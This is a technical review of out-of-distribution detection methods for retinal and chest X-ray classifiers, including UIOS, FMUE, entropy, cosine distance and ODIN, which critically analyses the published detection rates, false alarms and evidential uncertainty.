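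| Method | Unseen diseases, five clinics | Unseen diseases, JSIEC | Unusable photographs | OCT | OCT angiography | VOC 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 71.96 | 69.92 | 54.32 | 1.40 | 59.21 | 73.56 |
| Ensemble | 79.20 | 81.08 | 71.11 | 5.49 | 100.00 | 83.85 |
| Entropy | 82.61 | 83.27 | 84.62 | 2.72 | 0.00 | 44.85 |
| Test-time augmentation | 56.30 | 58.37 | 55.63 | 26.10 | 2.96 | 48.90 |
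| UIOS | 86.67 | 82.27 | 89.40 | 99.81 | 99.01 | 96.18 |

UIOS flagged the most images on four of the six sets. Entropy flagged five more images than UIOS on the JSIEC diseases, and the ensemble flagged three more than UIOS on OCT angiography. UIOS and entropy each took 0.34 milliseconds per image, while dropout, which makes repeated passes, took 18.11.

UIOS and entropy differed most on images that are not fundus photographs. UIOS missed about 13 of the 6,936 OCT scans, while entropy missed more than 6,700. Of the 1,066 unusable photographs, UIOS caught only about 50 more than entropy did.

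### OCT scans and poor photographs change places

Entropy flags most unusable photographs but almost no OCT scans. UIOS detects OCT scans at a higher rate than any of the other five sets and misses about one in ten unusable photographs. Entropy has higher detection rates on all three sets of fundus photographs than on any of the three sets of other images, while the reverse is true for UIOS.

UIOS detects far-OOD images more easily than near-OOD ones, as expected, but entropy and test-time augmentation do not. The order of difficulty therefore depends on the score as well as the images. Grouping these outlier sets by detection difficulty, as Zhang and colleagues did for ImageNet, would give opposite results for entropy and UIOS.

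Entropy missed nearly all the OCT scans and, at the same threshold, flagged them less often than ordinary fundus photographs. Wang and colleagues did not report how many familiar photographs entropy flagged, but their F1 scores allow a rough estimate. On the main test set, removing the flagged photographs raised entropy's average F1 from 91.46% to 99.05%. Given the size of each class, this corresponds to about 155 misdiagnoses before removal and fewer than 20 after, so entropy must have flagged at least roughly 7% of the test photographs. It flagged only 2.72% of the OCT scans and none of the OCT angiography images. The same estimate for dropout gives at least 4% of familiar photographs, against 1.40% of OCT scans.

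Wang and colleagues point out that outliers can have low entropy, which leads to confident but wrong predictions. A blurred retinal photograph may leave several diagnoses plausible, while an OCT scan may happen to produce a strong output for only one, but the study did not test this explanation.

The VOC results are a poor guide to the OCT results. The ensemble flagged 83.85% of the everyday photographs but only 5.49% of the OCT scans, and dropout flagged 73.56% and 1.40%. A hospital that tested either method only on VOC might conclude that the method recognised foreign images fairly well, but an eye clinic is much more likely to send the classifier an OCT scan by mistake than an everyday photograph. A simple colour check might catch most of these scans, because OCT images are usually grey and fundus photographs are reddish.

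UIOS and the entropy method use differently trained networks, so their results could differ because of the training, the scoring formula or both. Computing entropy from the UIOS network, or the energy score from the standard one, would have helped to separate these effects. Omitting the energy score matters especially because it is so close to u. The comparison also leaves out Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours, so it does not show how feature-based scores would rank the six sets.

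The OCT angiography results range from 0% for entropy to 100% for the ensemble, which also suggests that the 304 images give much less information than 304 unrelated outliers would. They all came from one clinic and probably look much alike, so a small change in the network could move nearly all of them across the threshold together.

### False alarms on known conditions

At the threshold behind its detection rates, UIOS also flagged many photographs of the nine conditions it had learned.

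| Test set of known conditions | Photographs | Flagged | Flagged despite a correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test set | 2,010 | 9.75% | 8.06% |
| JSIEC | 435 | 23.22% | 15.40% |
| Early or ambiguous cases | 3,716 | 47.55% | 30.09% |

These rates count against UIOS, but they do not account for its results. UIOS flagged 89.40% of the unusable photographs and 9.75% of the main test set, although both came from the same five clinics. At JSIEC it flagged 82.27% of the unseen diseases and 23.22% of the known ones. The score clearly separates these groups, and for OCT scans the separation is almost complete.

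The false alarms would still create a lot of work. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 photographs, of which 50 are unusable and the other 950 resemble the JSIEC photographs of known conditions. At the published rates, UIOS would flag about 45 of the unusable photographs and 221 of the others, so only about one in six flagged photographs would be unusable. If the other 950 instead resembled those in the main test set, the share would be about one in three.

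UIOS also flags some conditions more often than others. In the main test set, it flagged 2 of 425 healthy eyes but 72 of 333 eyes with diabetic retinopathy. In the JSIEC set, it flagged 20 of 38 healthy eyes. That sample is small, but if the rate held elsewhere, using UIOS at another hospital could send about half of the healthy patients' photographs to a doctor, and most people who attend a screening programme are healthy.

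Some of these flags are useful. UIOS misdiagnosed more than a third of the early and ambiguous cases it flagged, and a doctor would want to see those. When Wang and colleagues removed the flagged photographs, the F1 score on this set rose from 77.15% to 91.91%, but the higher score covers only the 1,949 photographs that remained, slightly more than half of the set.

Wang and colleagues list the flags on correctly diagnosed photographs as a limitation. They do not report what share of these photographs the other four methods flag, or the thresholds those methods use. The methods in the detection table may therefore produce quite different numbers of false alarms, and a modest difference between them, such as 89.40% against 84.62% on unusable photographs, could come from the choice of threshold. That choice is much less likely to explain the difference between 99.81% and 2.72% on OCT scans.

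### Blurred images among the unseen diseases

Of the 502 images in the JSIEC set of unseen diseases, 159 are labelled "blur fundus", which describes the photograph rather than a disease. Almost a third of this near-OOD set therefore tests detection of blurred images rather than unseen diseases.

UIOS flagged 413 of the 502 images. If those included every blurred one, it flagged 254 of the remaining 343, or 74%. If it flagged blurred images at the same rate as the unusable photographs from the clinics, it flagged about 79% of the others. Either way, the published 82.27% probably overstates how well UIOS recognises an unseen abnormality in a JSIEC photograph. The set also has 50 images labelled "large optic cup". The cup is the hollow in the head of the optic nerve, and Wang and colleagues used its enlargement as one sign of glaucoma, so the network could reasonably find evidence for a known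 disease in some of these images.

The 1,380 images from the five clinics are a better test of unseen disease, because each shows one of six named diseases. UIOS flagged 86.67% of them and entropy flagged 82.61%. Both methods are useful here, although UIOS still misses about one image in seven.

### Whether evidence measures uncertainty

A value of u above the threshold does not correspond to a stable chance of error. UIOS had misdiagnosed about 17% of the photographs flagged in the main test set, compared with about 37% of those flagged among the early and ambiguous cases. These results fit poorly with Wang and colleagues' claim that the evidential method gives "well-calibrated uncertainty estimates" that agree with the model's true confidence level.

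Broader criticism comes from Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*. Uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge should shrink as a model sees more data. For a large family of evidential losses, they proved that training instead pulls the Dirichlet parameters towards a fixed target:

α(c) → 1 + (1/λ) × P(c | image)

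P(c | image) is the true probability of each class, and λ is the weight of the penalty that keeps the distribution close to flat. The target does not depend on the amount of training data, and summing it over the classes gives S = K + 1/λ for every familiar image. Even with unlimited data, u would therefore settle at a value set by the researchers' choice of λ. With nine classes and λ = 0.01, for example, S would be 109 and u would be 0.083.

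Shen and colleagues then trained networks on different amounts of real data. With more data, accuracy improved but the measured uncertainty stayed almost constant. In another experiment, they trained networks on CIFAR-10 with λ between 0.0001 and 0.1 and tested them on four sets of outliers. Smaller values of λ consistently gave better detection. They conclude that evidential networks are better understood as energy-based OOD detectors, which learn to give high totals to familiar images, than as measures of epistemic uncertainty.

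The theorem does not apply directly to UIOS, because the UIOS penalty leaves out evidence for the correct class and the loss has an additional −log b(true) term. For a photograph with only one plausible diagnosis, the first and third parts of the loss keep falling as evidence for that diagnosis grows, while the penalty stays the same, so the evidence has no fixed target. How much evidence a familiar photograph receives depends on details such as the length of training. The figure of 68.7 therefore applies only to this network, and anyone who retrains UIOS would need to set a new threshold.

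*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) compares evidential uncertainty with a reference distribution and similarly finds that the values have no quantitative meaning in general. It adds that OOD detection needs only the relative order of the scores, which probably explains why evidential methods do well at it. This criticism therefore doesn't undermine the 99.81% on OCT scans, but it gives doctors good reason not to interpret u = 0.1 as a 10% chance of error.

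Another criticism is more relevant to the false alarms. In *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning*, Davies, Cerutti and colleagues (2023) found that the total evidence can sometimes reveal an image's class, which they traced to a bias related to misclassification. They suspect that the penalty on wrong evidence causes uncertainty from ambiguous images to be confused with uncertainty from unfamiliar ones. The UIOS results look consistent with this, since the network flagged diabetic retinopathy far more often than healthy eyes in the same test set. A UIOS flag may therefore mean that a disease is hard to classify, even when the photograph is in-distribution.

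Researchers still use the score and are still revising the training behind it. *probly* (2026), a software library for measuring uncertainty, computes K/S as its evidential score. The penalty weight still depends on the dataset, with final settings of 1.0 for CIFAR-10 and 0.01 for ImageNet. *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) calls the approach promising but proposes to rebuild it within a probabilistic framework.

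### Later tests of the same idea

No independent group seems to have repeated the experiment with all six outlier sets. A replication would be valuable because the authors developed UIOS and also ran the methods they compared it with. Their code and the JSIEC, RETOUCH and VOC images are public, but other researchers have to request the training photographs and the 1,066 unusable ones. An outside group could train a new fundus classifier and check the OCT result with public outliers, but it would need the authors' help to check the result for unusable photographs on the same images.

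*Clinician-Friendly Foundation Models for Ophthalmic Image Diagnostics without Fine-Tuning or Technical Barriers* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is the closest work to a repeat of the earlier study and shares many of its authors. It presents GlobeReady, which diagnoses a photograph by finding the most similar labelled examples in a reference library. To measure uncertainty, GlobeReady makes 100 passes over each reference image with Monte Carlo dropout, then scores a new photograph by its similarity to the resulting sets of features.

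GlobeReady flagged 94.6% of 1,066 low-quality fundus photographs. The UIOS study used the same number of images, so this is very likely the same set, on which dropout flagged only 54.32% in 2023. GlobeReady also uses dropout, but applies it to similarities between images instead of class probabilities, and its much larger network was trained on eye images before the test. At the same threshold, GlobeReady also flagged 20.8% of known cases despite diagnosing them correctly. UIOS raised such false alarms on 8.06% of its main test set. The photographs of known conditions differ between the two studies, so these percentages don't show which system is better, but part of the gain may come from a stricter threshold for accepting a photograph.

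GlobeReady was also tested on 7,257 fundus photographs of 49 diseases absent from its reference library. It flagged between 66.7% and 100% of the photographs of each disease, including 90.2% of the 2,097 photographs of epiretinal membrane, a thin layer of scar tissue on the retina. These diseases were "unseen" in a weaker sense than in the UIOS study, because the real images used to pretrain GlobeReady covered 414 clinical categories and probably included many of the 49 diseases.

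In the 2025 study, GlobeReady handles fundus photographs and OCT scans as separate tasks with separate libraries, so the study did not test whether a system set up for fundus photographs would flag an OCT scan or an everyday photograph. *Enhancing Diagnostic Reliability of Foundation Model with Uncertainty Estimation in OCT Images* (2024) retrained UIOS on OCT scans to compare it with a newer model, FMUE, so it tested the score on a different task. The evidence that entropy and UIOS rank OCT scans and unusable photographs in opposite orders therefore comes only from the 2023 experiment.

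## OCT classifiers given unknown diseases, poor scans and other machines' scans

For a classifier trained on OCT, OCT scans are in-distribution and fundus photographs are far-OOD. The outliers that matter most to a clinic are OCT scans that show a disease absent from the training data or are too poor to read. If the training data includes a disease but not scans from a particular manufacturer's machine, a scan of that disease from that machine is a covariate shift, and a detector may flag it even when the classifier diagnoses it correctly.

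### FMUE, a foundation model with an evidential output

Many of the researchers behind UIOS also developed FMUE ("foundation model with uncertainty estimation"). The preprint *Enhancing Diagnostic Reliability of Foundation Model with Uncertainty Estimation in OCT Images* describes its first version. FMUE starts from RETFound, a large network that an earlier team pretrained on fundus photographs and OCT scans. The FMUE team kept RETFound's weights fixed, trained small extra layers inside it, and added an evidential output like UIOS's.

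The dataset contains 102,224 scans of 11 conditions, including the normal retina. All come from two models of Topcon machine at the Joint Shantou International Eye Center. The team split the scans by patient into training, validation and test sets. The scans show only 881 eyes, about 116 scans per eye, so they carry much less independent information than the same number of scans from different eyes would.

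The team set the threshold without using outliers. They removed validation scans one at a time, most uncertain first, and recalculated the accuracy and the share of diseased eyes among the remaining scans. They stopped once either value fell below its starting level. Removing uncertain scans usually raises accuracy, so the process probably stops because the share of diseased eyes has fallen. If so, the threshold depends partly on the mix of patients in the validation set.

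The table shows the percentage of scans that FMUE flagged at this threshold, next to the results for UIOS retrained on OCT.

| Scans | Number | FMUE | UIOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known conditions, clinic's own machines | 19,046 | 9.92 | 12.21 |
| Known conditions, five public collections | 7,416 | 47.86 | 43.55 |
| Unseen diseases, clinic's own machines | 6,656 | 84.72 | 81.60 |
| Unseen diseases, other institutions | 497 | 89.55 | 86.39 |
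| Low-quality scans, clinic's own machine | 793 | 91.17 | 89.91 |

On scans from the clinic's own machines, FMUE flagged more outliers than UIOS but fewer scans of known conditions, so a stricter threshold can't explain its advantage there. But the advantage is small, at ten images for the low-quality scans.

Both models have an evidential output, so the comparison can't show whether that output helps. The team also trained an ordinary classifier from RETFound but treated it as unable to detect outliers. The obvious baseline would have been the entropy of its softmax probabilities, which takes almost no extra computation.

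The low-quality scans were also easy to detect, because they were "indistinguishable" images ruined by severe opacity, artefacts or loss of resolution. The graders had removed poor scans, uncertain diagnoses and eyes with more than one retinal disease from the 11 known conditions. The test therefore compares unreadable scans with hand-picked clear ones and leaves out mediocre scans. In a working clinic, more than 9.92% of ordinary scans would probably be flagged.

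FMUE's flags also don't seem to match the scans doctors find hard. Two ophthalmologists diagnosed 1,000 of the test scans and disagreed on 42.5%, but their disagreements were not significantly associated with FMUE's uncertainty. The doctors saw only single slices, whereas in practice they usually look through the whole volume.

*Enhancing AI reliability* (Peng, Lin and colleagues, 2024), the journal version, covers 16 conditions. Its model's F1 score is 95.74%, or 97.44% after removing flagged scans. The paper reports similar performance on two external test sets, one from the same type of machine and one from different machines. The model has five more known conditions than the preprint's, which changes which diseases count as unknown, so the preprint's detection rates may not apply to it.

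### False alarms on scans from other machines

The five public collections contain only conditions that FMUE was trained on, and the team again kept only scans with characteristic features. Most of the machines were new to FMUE, but the list includes one of the two Topcon machines used for training. RETOUCH scans, which were the OCT outliers in the fundus experiment, are in-distribution here.

| Collection | Scans | FMUE accuracy (%) | Flagged by FMUE (%) | Flagged by UIOS (%) |
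|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCTDL | 1,384 | 86.20 | 53.54 | 58.16 |
| OCTID | 388 | 78.09 | 64.18 | 67.27 |
| Kaggle | 1,000 | 76.80 | 72.50 | 71.80 |
| ROCC | 2,906 | 93.77 | 49.17 | 43.67 |
| RETOUCH | 1,738 | 91.66 | 65.02 | 11.22 |

These rates don't fit the published overall figure of 47.86%, which is lower than the rate for any single collection. Together they amount to 4,274 flagged scans, or 57.6% of the total, but the published figure corresponds to only 3,549. The difference of 725 is exactly the number flagged in the Kaggle collection. Counting all 1,000 Kaggle scans as accepted also gives exactly the published accuracy on accepted scans, 92.73%. The overall row was therefore almost certainly calculated without applying the threshold to the Kaggle scans.

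According to the preprint, FMUE correctly diagnosed but still flagged 40.40% of all the external scans, compared with 7.83% on the internal test set. The 40.40% figure contains the same mistake and should be about 47%. The correction also raises FMUE's accuracy on the scans it accepted to 98.1%.

Suppose a clinic connects FMUE to a new machine, 50 of the first 1,000 scans are unusable, and the published rates carry over. The last assumption is a strong one, because all 793 low-quality scans came from a Topcon machine and nobody has measured the rate for unusable scans from another machine. FMUE would flag about 46 of the unusable scans and 455 of the usable ones, so about one flag in eleven would mark an unusable scan. At the corrected rate, it would flag nearly 550 usable scans, and one flag in thirteen would mark an unusable one. On the clinic's original machines, the share would be about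 one in three.

FMUE's flags still help find misdiagnoses on scans from other machines. According to the corrected counts, FMUE misdiagnosed 834 of the 7,416 external scans and flagged 775 of those 834. About 18% of its flags marked a misdiagnosis, close to the 21% on the internal test set. But the share of scans misdiagnosed rose from 3.3% on the internal set to 11.2% on the external scans, while the share flagged rose from 9.9% to 57.6%, so most of the additional flags fell on correct diagnoses.

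A low flag rate can be worse if it leaves more misdiagnoses unflagged. On RETOUCH, UIOS flagged only 195 scans and caught 83 of its 357 misdiagnoses, while FMUE flagged 1,130 and caught 140 of its 145 misdiagnoses. UIOS would have given the clinic far fewer scans to check, but it would have missed 274 wrong diagnoses.

The FMUE team suggest that the difference between machines may have caused the false alarms, and plan to train on scans from more manufacturers. The collections also differ from the training data in their patients, hospitals and selection of images, so the whole increase can't be attributed to the machine. Scanning the same eyes on two machines would isolate the machine's effect.

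The same problem affects the result for unseen diseases at other institutions. FMUE flagged 89.55% of these 497 scans, compared with 84.72% on the clinic's own machines, but it would probably have flagged many of the 497 whatever disease they showed. More than half came from OCTDL and OCTID, where FMUE also flagged 54% and 64% of scans showing known conditions. It flagged unseen diseases about 75 percentage points more often than known ones on the clinic's own machines, but only about 32 points more often elsewhere.

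### Cosine distance and the staging of macular degeneration

The FMUE paper tested no feature-based score. *Few-shot out-of-distribution detection for automated screening in retinal OCT images* (Araújo, Aresta and colleagues, 2023) compared several kinds of score on the same network. The network sorts scans into four classes: a normal retina, early or intermediate age-related macular degeneration, the "wet" late form with abnormal vessels, and geographic atrophy, the late form in which retinal cells die. It was pretrained on ImageNet and used the central slice of each OCT volume.

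The test set has 505 scans of these four classes. The near outliers are 162 scans of diabetic macular oedema (swelling of the central retina), 114 of retinal vein occlusion and 19 of Stargardt disease, an inherited disorder. The far outliers are 216 fundus photographs. For the near outliers, the team averaged the AUROC over random subsets with equal numbers of each disease, so the 19 Stargardt scans count for a third of the result.

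One of their scores is the cosine distance. Using h for the features of a scan and μ(c) for the average features of class c, it is:

s = 1 − max over c of (h · μ(c)) / (‖h‖ ‖μ(c)‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so the score depends on the direction of h but not its length. In the earlier three-class example, the ordinary image has a cosine distance of 0.02 and the outlier 0.15. Like the nearest-neighbour score, cosine distance can't distinguish that outlier from a point well inside the first class, but it requires only one stored vector per class.

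The table gives the AUROC in percent for a selection of networks and scores.

| Network or method | Score | Near: other diseases | Far: fundus photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Maximum probability | 69.1 | 61.3 |
| Softmax | Entropy | 70.6 | 61.4 |
| Softmax | Mahalanobis | 65.6 | 89.4 |
| Softmax | Cosine distance | 85.1 | 99.4 |
| Evidential | Evidential uncertainty | 64.7 | 64.4 |
| Evidential | Cosine distance | 81.7 | 99.6 |
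| Monte Carlo dropout | Entropy | 71.5 | 82.5 |
| Test-time augmentation | Entropy | 71.4 | 97.6 |
| Ensemble of 20 networks | Entropy | 71.7 | 99.1 |
| ODIN | Maximum probability | 77.3 | 38.6 |

In the study by Araújo and colleagues, the entropy of a single softmax network detected fundus photographs less well than unfamiliar retinal diseases. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern with the image types swapped, as entropy did worse on OCT scans than on unfamiliar diseases. The two groups got different results with evidential scores. Wang and colleagues' method, UIOS, flagged 99.81% of OCT scans, but the evidential score of Araújo and colleagues was poor on both fundus photographs and unfamiliar diseases. Araújo and colleagues' network probably lacked the extra loss term in UIOS, and the two studies used different architectures, but the results still show that evidential scores do not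 always detect foreign images almost perfectly.

Cosine distance on that evidential network's features separated the fundus photographs almost perfectly, so the features did contain the information needed to detect them. The FMUE preprint contrasts its own results with the low evidential results of Araújo and colleagues, but does not mention the cosine results from the same network.

Ensembles also behaved differently in the two studies. Araújo and colleagues trained 20 networks with different starting weights in the newly added layers, and the entropy of their combined output detected nearly all fundus photographs. The ensemble of saved copies in the fundus study flagged only 5.49% of OCT scans. This fits the suspicion that the predictions of such copies are too similar, although that study also tested the reverse case, a fundus classifier given OCT scans. Results also depend on how the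 outputs are combined. Using the mean of the entropies computed class by class, the same 20 networks gave an AUROC of 21.0% on the same photographs.

Tuning ODIN on one kind of outlier can make it worse at detecting another. Araújo and colleagues chose its temperature and pixel shift using 300 scans of the near-outlier diseases. On new scans of those diseases it beat the plain softmax score, but on fundus photographs its AUROC fell from 61.3% to 38.6%. This is well below chance, meaning that it tended to score fundus photographs as more familiar than ordinary OCT scans. Liang and colleagues, by contrast, had found on natural photographs that the choice of tuning outliers seemed to matter little.

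Mahalanobis distance uses the same features as cosine distance but did much worse. Araújo and colleagues think the features probably violate its Gaussian assumption, as Sun and colleagues had found for a network trained on photographs. Araújo's group didn't test this directly, and cosine distance could also have done better because it ignores the length of the feature vectors. Feature-based methods shouldn't be recommended as a group, since on near outliers Mahalanobis distance did worse than the softmax score it is supposed to improve on.

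### Outlier exposure with a handful of scans

Araújo and colleagues also tried outlier exposure, which means training the network with some real outliers. One version asks for an even spread of probabilities on these images. It adds the following term to the usual loss, with K as the number of classes and λ as a weight:

λ × average over exposed outliers of −(1/K) Σ log p(c)

This term is smallest when every class gets a probability of 1/K. The other version, the reject bucket, adds a fifth class for outliers and uses that class's probability as the OOD score. Neither version made the network noticeably worse at staging macular degeneration.

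Large collections of labelled OCT outliers are expensive, so the team tested how few would be enough. They showed the network the same few scans in about half of the training batches and ran each experiment with five different selections of scans. These are the near-outlier results for the reject-bucket network.

| Exposed scans per disease | AUROC, cosine distance | AUROC, reject-bucket probability |
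|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.1 | not applicable |
| 1 | 88.3 | 85.2 |
| 4 | 91.1 | 93.5 |
| 8 | 93.7 | 96.4 |

Exposing the classifier to eight scans of each disease, 24 in all, raised the AUROC of cosine distance from 85.1% to 93.7%. The abstract's figure of about 10% is the relative improvement. With eight scans per disease, the reject-bucket probability did better still, but it did poorly on images unlike those it was trained to reject. With four scans per disease, its AUROC on fundus photographs was 67.1%, compared with 99.2% for cosine distance.

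The diseases in the table are no longer unknown, because the network learned from examples of all three. Exposing it to one disease and testing it on another is closer to the original problem. Exposure to Stargardt disease changed the detection of diabetic oedema by only −3.4% to +3.3%, depending on the method and the number of scans. Exposure to diabetic oedema had a similarly small effect on the detection of Stargardt disease.

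Exposure to either diabetic oedema or vein occlusion did help the network detect the other. Both can cause fluid in the retina, and among the four known classes only wet macular degeneration does. The network could therefore learn that fluid means wet macular degeneration, and assign other diseases with fluid to that class with little uncertainty. A few scans showing fluid from another disease correct this. Stargardt scans don't, because the disease involves no fluid and looks more like geographic atrophy.

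A clinic whose classifier knows only one disease that causes fluid could benefit from this by adding a handful of scans of other such diseases to the training set, which would take little effort. For a disease that nobody thought to include, the 85.1% without exposure is more realistic.

The same shortcut may partly explain why FMUE's evidential score did so much better on unseen diseases than Araújo and colleagues' score did. FMUE was trained on several diseases that can cause fluid, including diabetic retinopathy and vein occlusion, so it couldn't identify a class from fluid alone. It also had far more training scans and a network pretrained on retinal images. No experiment has separated the effects of these differences.

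### Degraded scans and new scanners in later studies

Araújo and colleagues trained and tested on scans from the same two manufacturers, so they didn't measure the effect of a new machine. Zhang, Quellec and colleagues (2025) measured its effect on diagnosis in *A robust deep learning classifier for screening multiple retinal diseases*. They divided 663 OCT volumes from Heidelberg machines in Brest, France, into five parts, developed a classifier on four and tested it on the fifth. Its average AUROC for distinguishing the diagnoses was 96.3% on the fifth part, 91.6% on OCTDL scans from an Optovue machine in Russia, and 99.6% on scans from a Heidelberg machine in Iran.

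Accuracy therefore doesn't necessarily fall at a new hospital with a new population when the type of machine stays the same. The comparison is uneven, though, because the Iranian set has only three diagnoses, while the Russian set has five and contains single slices instead of volumes. The study did not test outlier detection, so it doesn't show whether this classifier would raise as many false alarms on OCTDL as FMUE did.

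Poor image quality can cause the opposite failure, in which a detector accepts too many wrong diagnoses. In *RetiDual-Select*, Han and De Wilde (2026) combined RETFound with MedSigLIP, an image encoder trained on medical images and text. They degraded OCT scans from two public collections with blur, noise, lower contrast, lower brightness and JPEG compression, each at three strengths. They used a separate score, based on the two models' confidence and disagreement, to decide which diagnoses needed human review.

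They set the review threshold on clean validation scans, aiming for at most 2% errors among the accepted diagnoses. The threshold met this target on clean test scans, with error rates of 0.11% on the Kermany-4 collection and 1.35% on OCT-C8. On the degraded scans, the same threshold kept the error rate within 2% under 12 of the 15 conditions for Kermany-4 but only 2 of the 15 for OCT-C8. Almost a third of the OCT-C8 images are exact copies of images in Kermany-4, so the two collections are not independent.

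Reducing contrast caused the largest failure. The strongest setting moved every pixel towards the image's average brightness, leaving 40% of its original difference from that average. This lowered RETFound's accuracy by about 40 percentage points on Kermany-4 and 57 on OCT-C8, but MedSigLIP's by only 2 or 3. Stretching the brightness range back out restored almost all of RETFound's accuracy, so the scans still showed the anatomy needed for a diagnosis. Correcting their contrast would therefore be more useful than rejecting them.

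This result is relevant to FMUE because FMUE also builds on RETFound. But Han and De Wilde trained only a final layer, while FMUE adapts the network's internal layers, so it might be less sensitive to contrast. The degradations were also synthetic and applied to finished images of otherwise good quality. A real scan through a cloudy lens may lose details that no rescaling can recover.

A single uncertainty flag doesn't show whether a clinic should repeat a scan, consult a specialist or recalibrate the system for a new machine. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Development of Foundation Model–Driven Full-Process 3D OCT Diagnostic System*, put quality control and anomaly detection before diagnosis, which would at least separate the first two cases. *Anatomy-Aware Unsupervised Detection and Localization of Retinal Abnormalities in Optical Coherence Tomography* (2026) describes a model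 that trains only on healthy scans and marks where a new scan differs from them. The model needs no list of diseases, but it would probably flag a familiar disease as readily as an unknown one, so it can't show whether a classifier's diagnosis of a diseased eye is reliable.

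## Early comparisons on chest X-rays, retinal photographs and tissue slides

Doubts about whether detectors transfer to medical images predate the retinal experiments. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection*, tested common detectors on chest X-rays, fundus photographs and tissue slides. They found the best methods "almost opposite" to those that Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) had found best on natural images, although both groups used the same code for the methods they both tested.

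### Unrelated, wrongly prepared and unseen images

Cao and colleagues sort outliers into three types by what went wrong before the image reached the model. The first is an image unrelated to the task, such as a cat picture or a knee X-ray given to a chest X-ray classifier. The second is the right kind of image, but acquired or prepared incorrectly, with a fault such as blur, underexposure, bad cropping or the wrong view of the body. The third is a correctly made image that shows a condition absent from the training data.

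| Training images | Unrelated | Wrongly prepared | Unseen condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal chest X-rays | Everyday photographs, digits, letters, noise, skeletal X-rays | Side views, front-to-back views, children's X-rays | Enlarged heart, nodule, mass, pneumothorax |
| Side-view chest X-rays | As above | Frontal views, children's X-rays | The same four |
| Fundus photographs | Everyday photographs, digits, letters, noise | Fundus images labelled "bad" or "outlier" | Photographs from a glaucoma collection |
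| Lymph-node slides | As for fundus photographs, plus blood smears | Slides of other tissues and stains | None |

The team took the wrongly prepared sets from public collections instead of blurring or cropping images, so the X-ray sets contain no images chosen for blur or bad exposure, although the definition mentions both. A child's chest X-ray may be flawless, and Hong and colleagues would call it a change of cohort, which they list separately from image quality and imaging view. Only the fundus set tests poor-quality images directly.

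The frontal X-ray test is also confounded, because its training images come from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and all its wrongly prepared images come from another collection, PadChest. A detector could succeed by recognising which collection an image came from. In the side-view test, both groups come from PadChest and many methods still did well, so they can at least recognise a different view.

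### Detectors that had already seen some outliers

For each type of image, Cao and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier pretrained on ImageNet. They then fitted every detector on a mixture of familiar images and outliers, and tested it on outliers from other collections. They used three outlier collections for fitting when the outliers were unrelated images, and one for each of the other two kinds of outlier. A detector for unseen X-ray conditions might therefore be fitted on nodules and tested on the other three conditions.

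The comparison includes the maximum softmax probability, ODIN, Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbours and autoencoders. Autoencoders are networks that compress an image and rebuild it, and using them for detection assumes that they rebuild unfamiliar images badly. The simplest method is a binary classifier, a logistic regression that learns to tell familiar features from unfamiliar ones.

Half of each test set was in-distribution, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. The paper shows its accuracies in bar charts without printed values. Many methods adequately detected unrelated and wrongly prepared images in the tests on X-rays and fundus photographs. No method was significantly more accurate than guessing at detecting unseen conditions in X-rays.

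Accuracy depends on a threshold, and one fitted on nodules may work poorly for enlarged hearts. A detector's scores could therefore partly separate the groups even when its accuracy is near 50%. That is still a poor result for detectors that had been given examples of one of the four conditions.

The binary classifier had the best average accuracy, and Cao and colleagues recommend it as the default. But the average includes the easy kinds of outlier, and the classifier is trained on real outliers, which makes it closer to outlier exposure than to a post-hoc score. In a follow-up on unrelated images, the gap between the top four methods also depended on how many outlier collections were available for fitting. A hospital with few examples of its likely faults may not see the same advantage.

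In later work, UIOS, FMUE and cosine distance all detected unseen retinal diseases much better than chance, so the earlier chance-level results on new diseases do not hold for medical images in general. Unrelated images are also not always easier to detect than new diseases. In the fundus experiment, entropy flagged far fewer OCT scans than unfamiliar eye diseases.

### The same detectors on photographs and on X-rays

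Berger, Paschali and colleagues (2021) made a more direct comparison in *Confidence-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* by running the same detectors on both natural photographs and medical images. For the photographs, they trained a network on CIFAR-10 and used pictures of house numbers as outliers.

For X-rays they used CheXpert, a large public collection. One network learned to tell an enlarged heart from a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and was then tested on X-rays showing fractures. The other learned to tell lung opacity (a whitish area in the lung) from pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and was tested on X-rays showing fractures or pneumonia. The team left out X-rays that showed both a known and an outlier condition. The table gives the AUROC in percent, averaged over three training runs, with the classifier's accuracy in the last row.

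| Method | CIFAR-10, house numbers | Heart or pneumothorax, fractures | Opacity or effusion, fractures and pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 93.9 | 67.8 | 45.8 |
| Ensemble | 96.0 | 70.4 | 44.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 98.4 | 58.0 | 52.6 |
| ODIN | 96.4 | 84.1 | 86.2 |
| ODIN, pixel shift only | 96.8 | 84.1 | 86.5 |
| ODIN, temperature only | 95.1 | 67.8 | 44.4 |
| Classifier accuracy | 95.2 | 88.8 | 75.8 |

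Mahalanobis distance was the best single-network method on photographs but the worst in the first X-ray test. In the second, it beat the softmax score, but at 52.6% it was barely better than guessing. The outliers in that test were also ambiguous. Pneumonia usually appears as a lung opacity, so many of them could show a sign the network had been trained to recognize.

Berger and colleagues first suspected that the X-ray network's feature space was too large. The layer they used had about 401,000 values, against about 41,000 in the photograph network. But shrinking the layer lowered the AUROC further, from 60% to between 55% and 56%, so they rejected this explanation. Plots of the features suggested another. The CIFAR-10 classes formed separate clusters with the house numbers outside them, while the two X-ray classes were less distinct and the fractures largely overlapped them. Fitting a Gaussian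 to each class does little to detect outliers that fall within those classes.

ODIN did well on X-rays because of its pixel shift. Berger and colleagues found that temperature scaling alone brought no improvement there, but this says little about X-rays, because both networks had only two classes. With two classes, the top probability is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−|z(1) − z(2)| / T))

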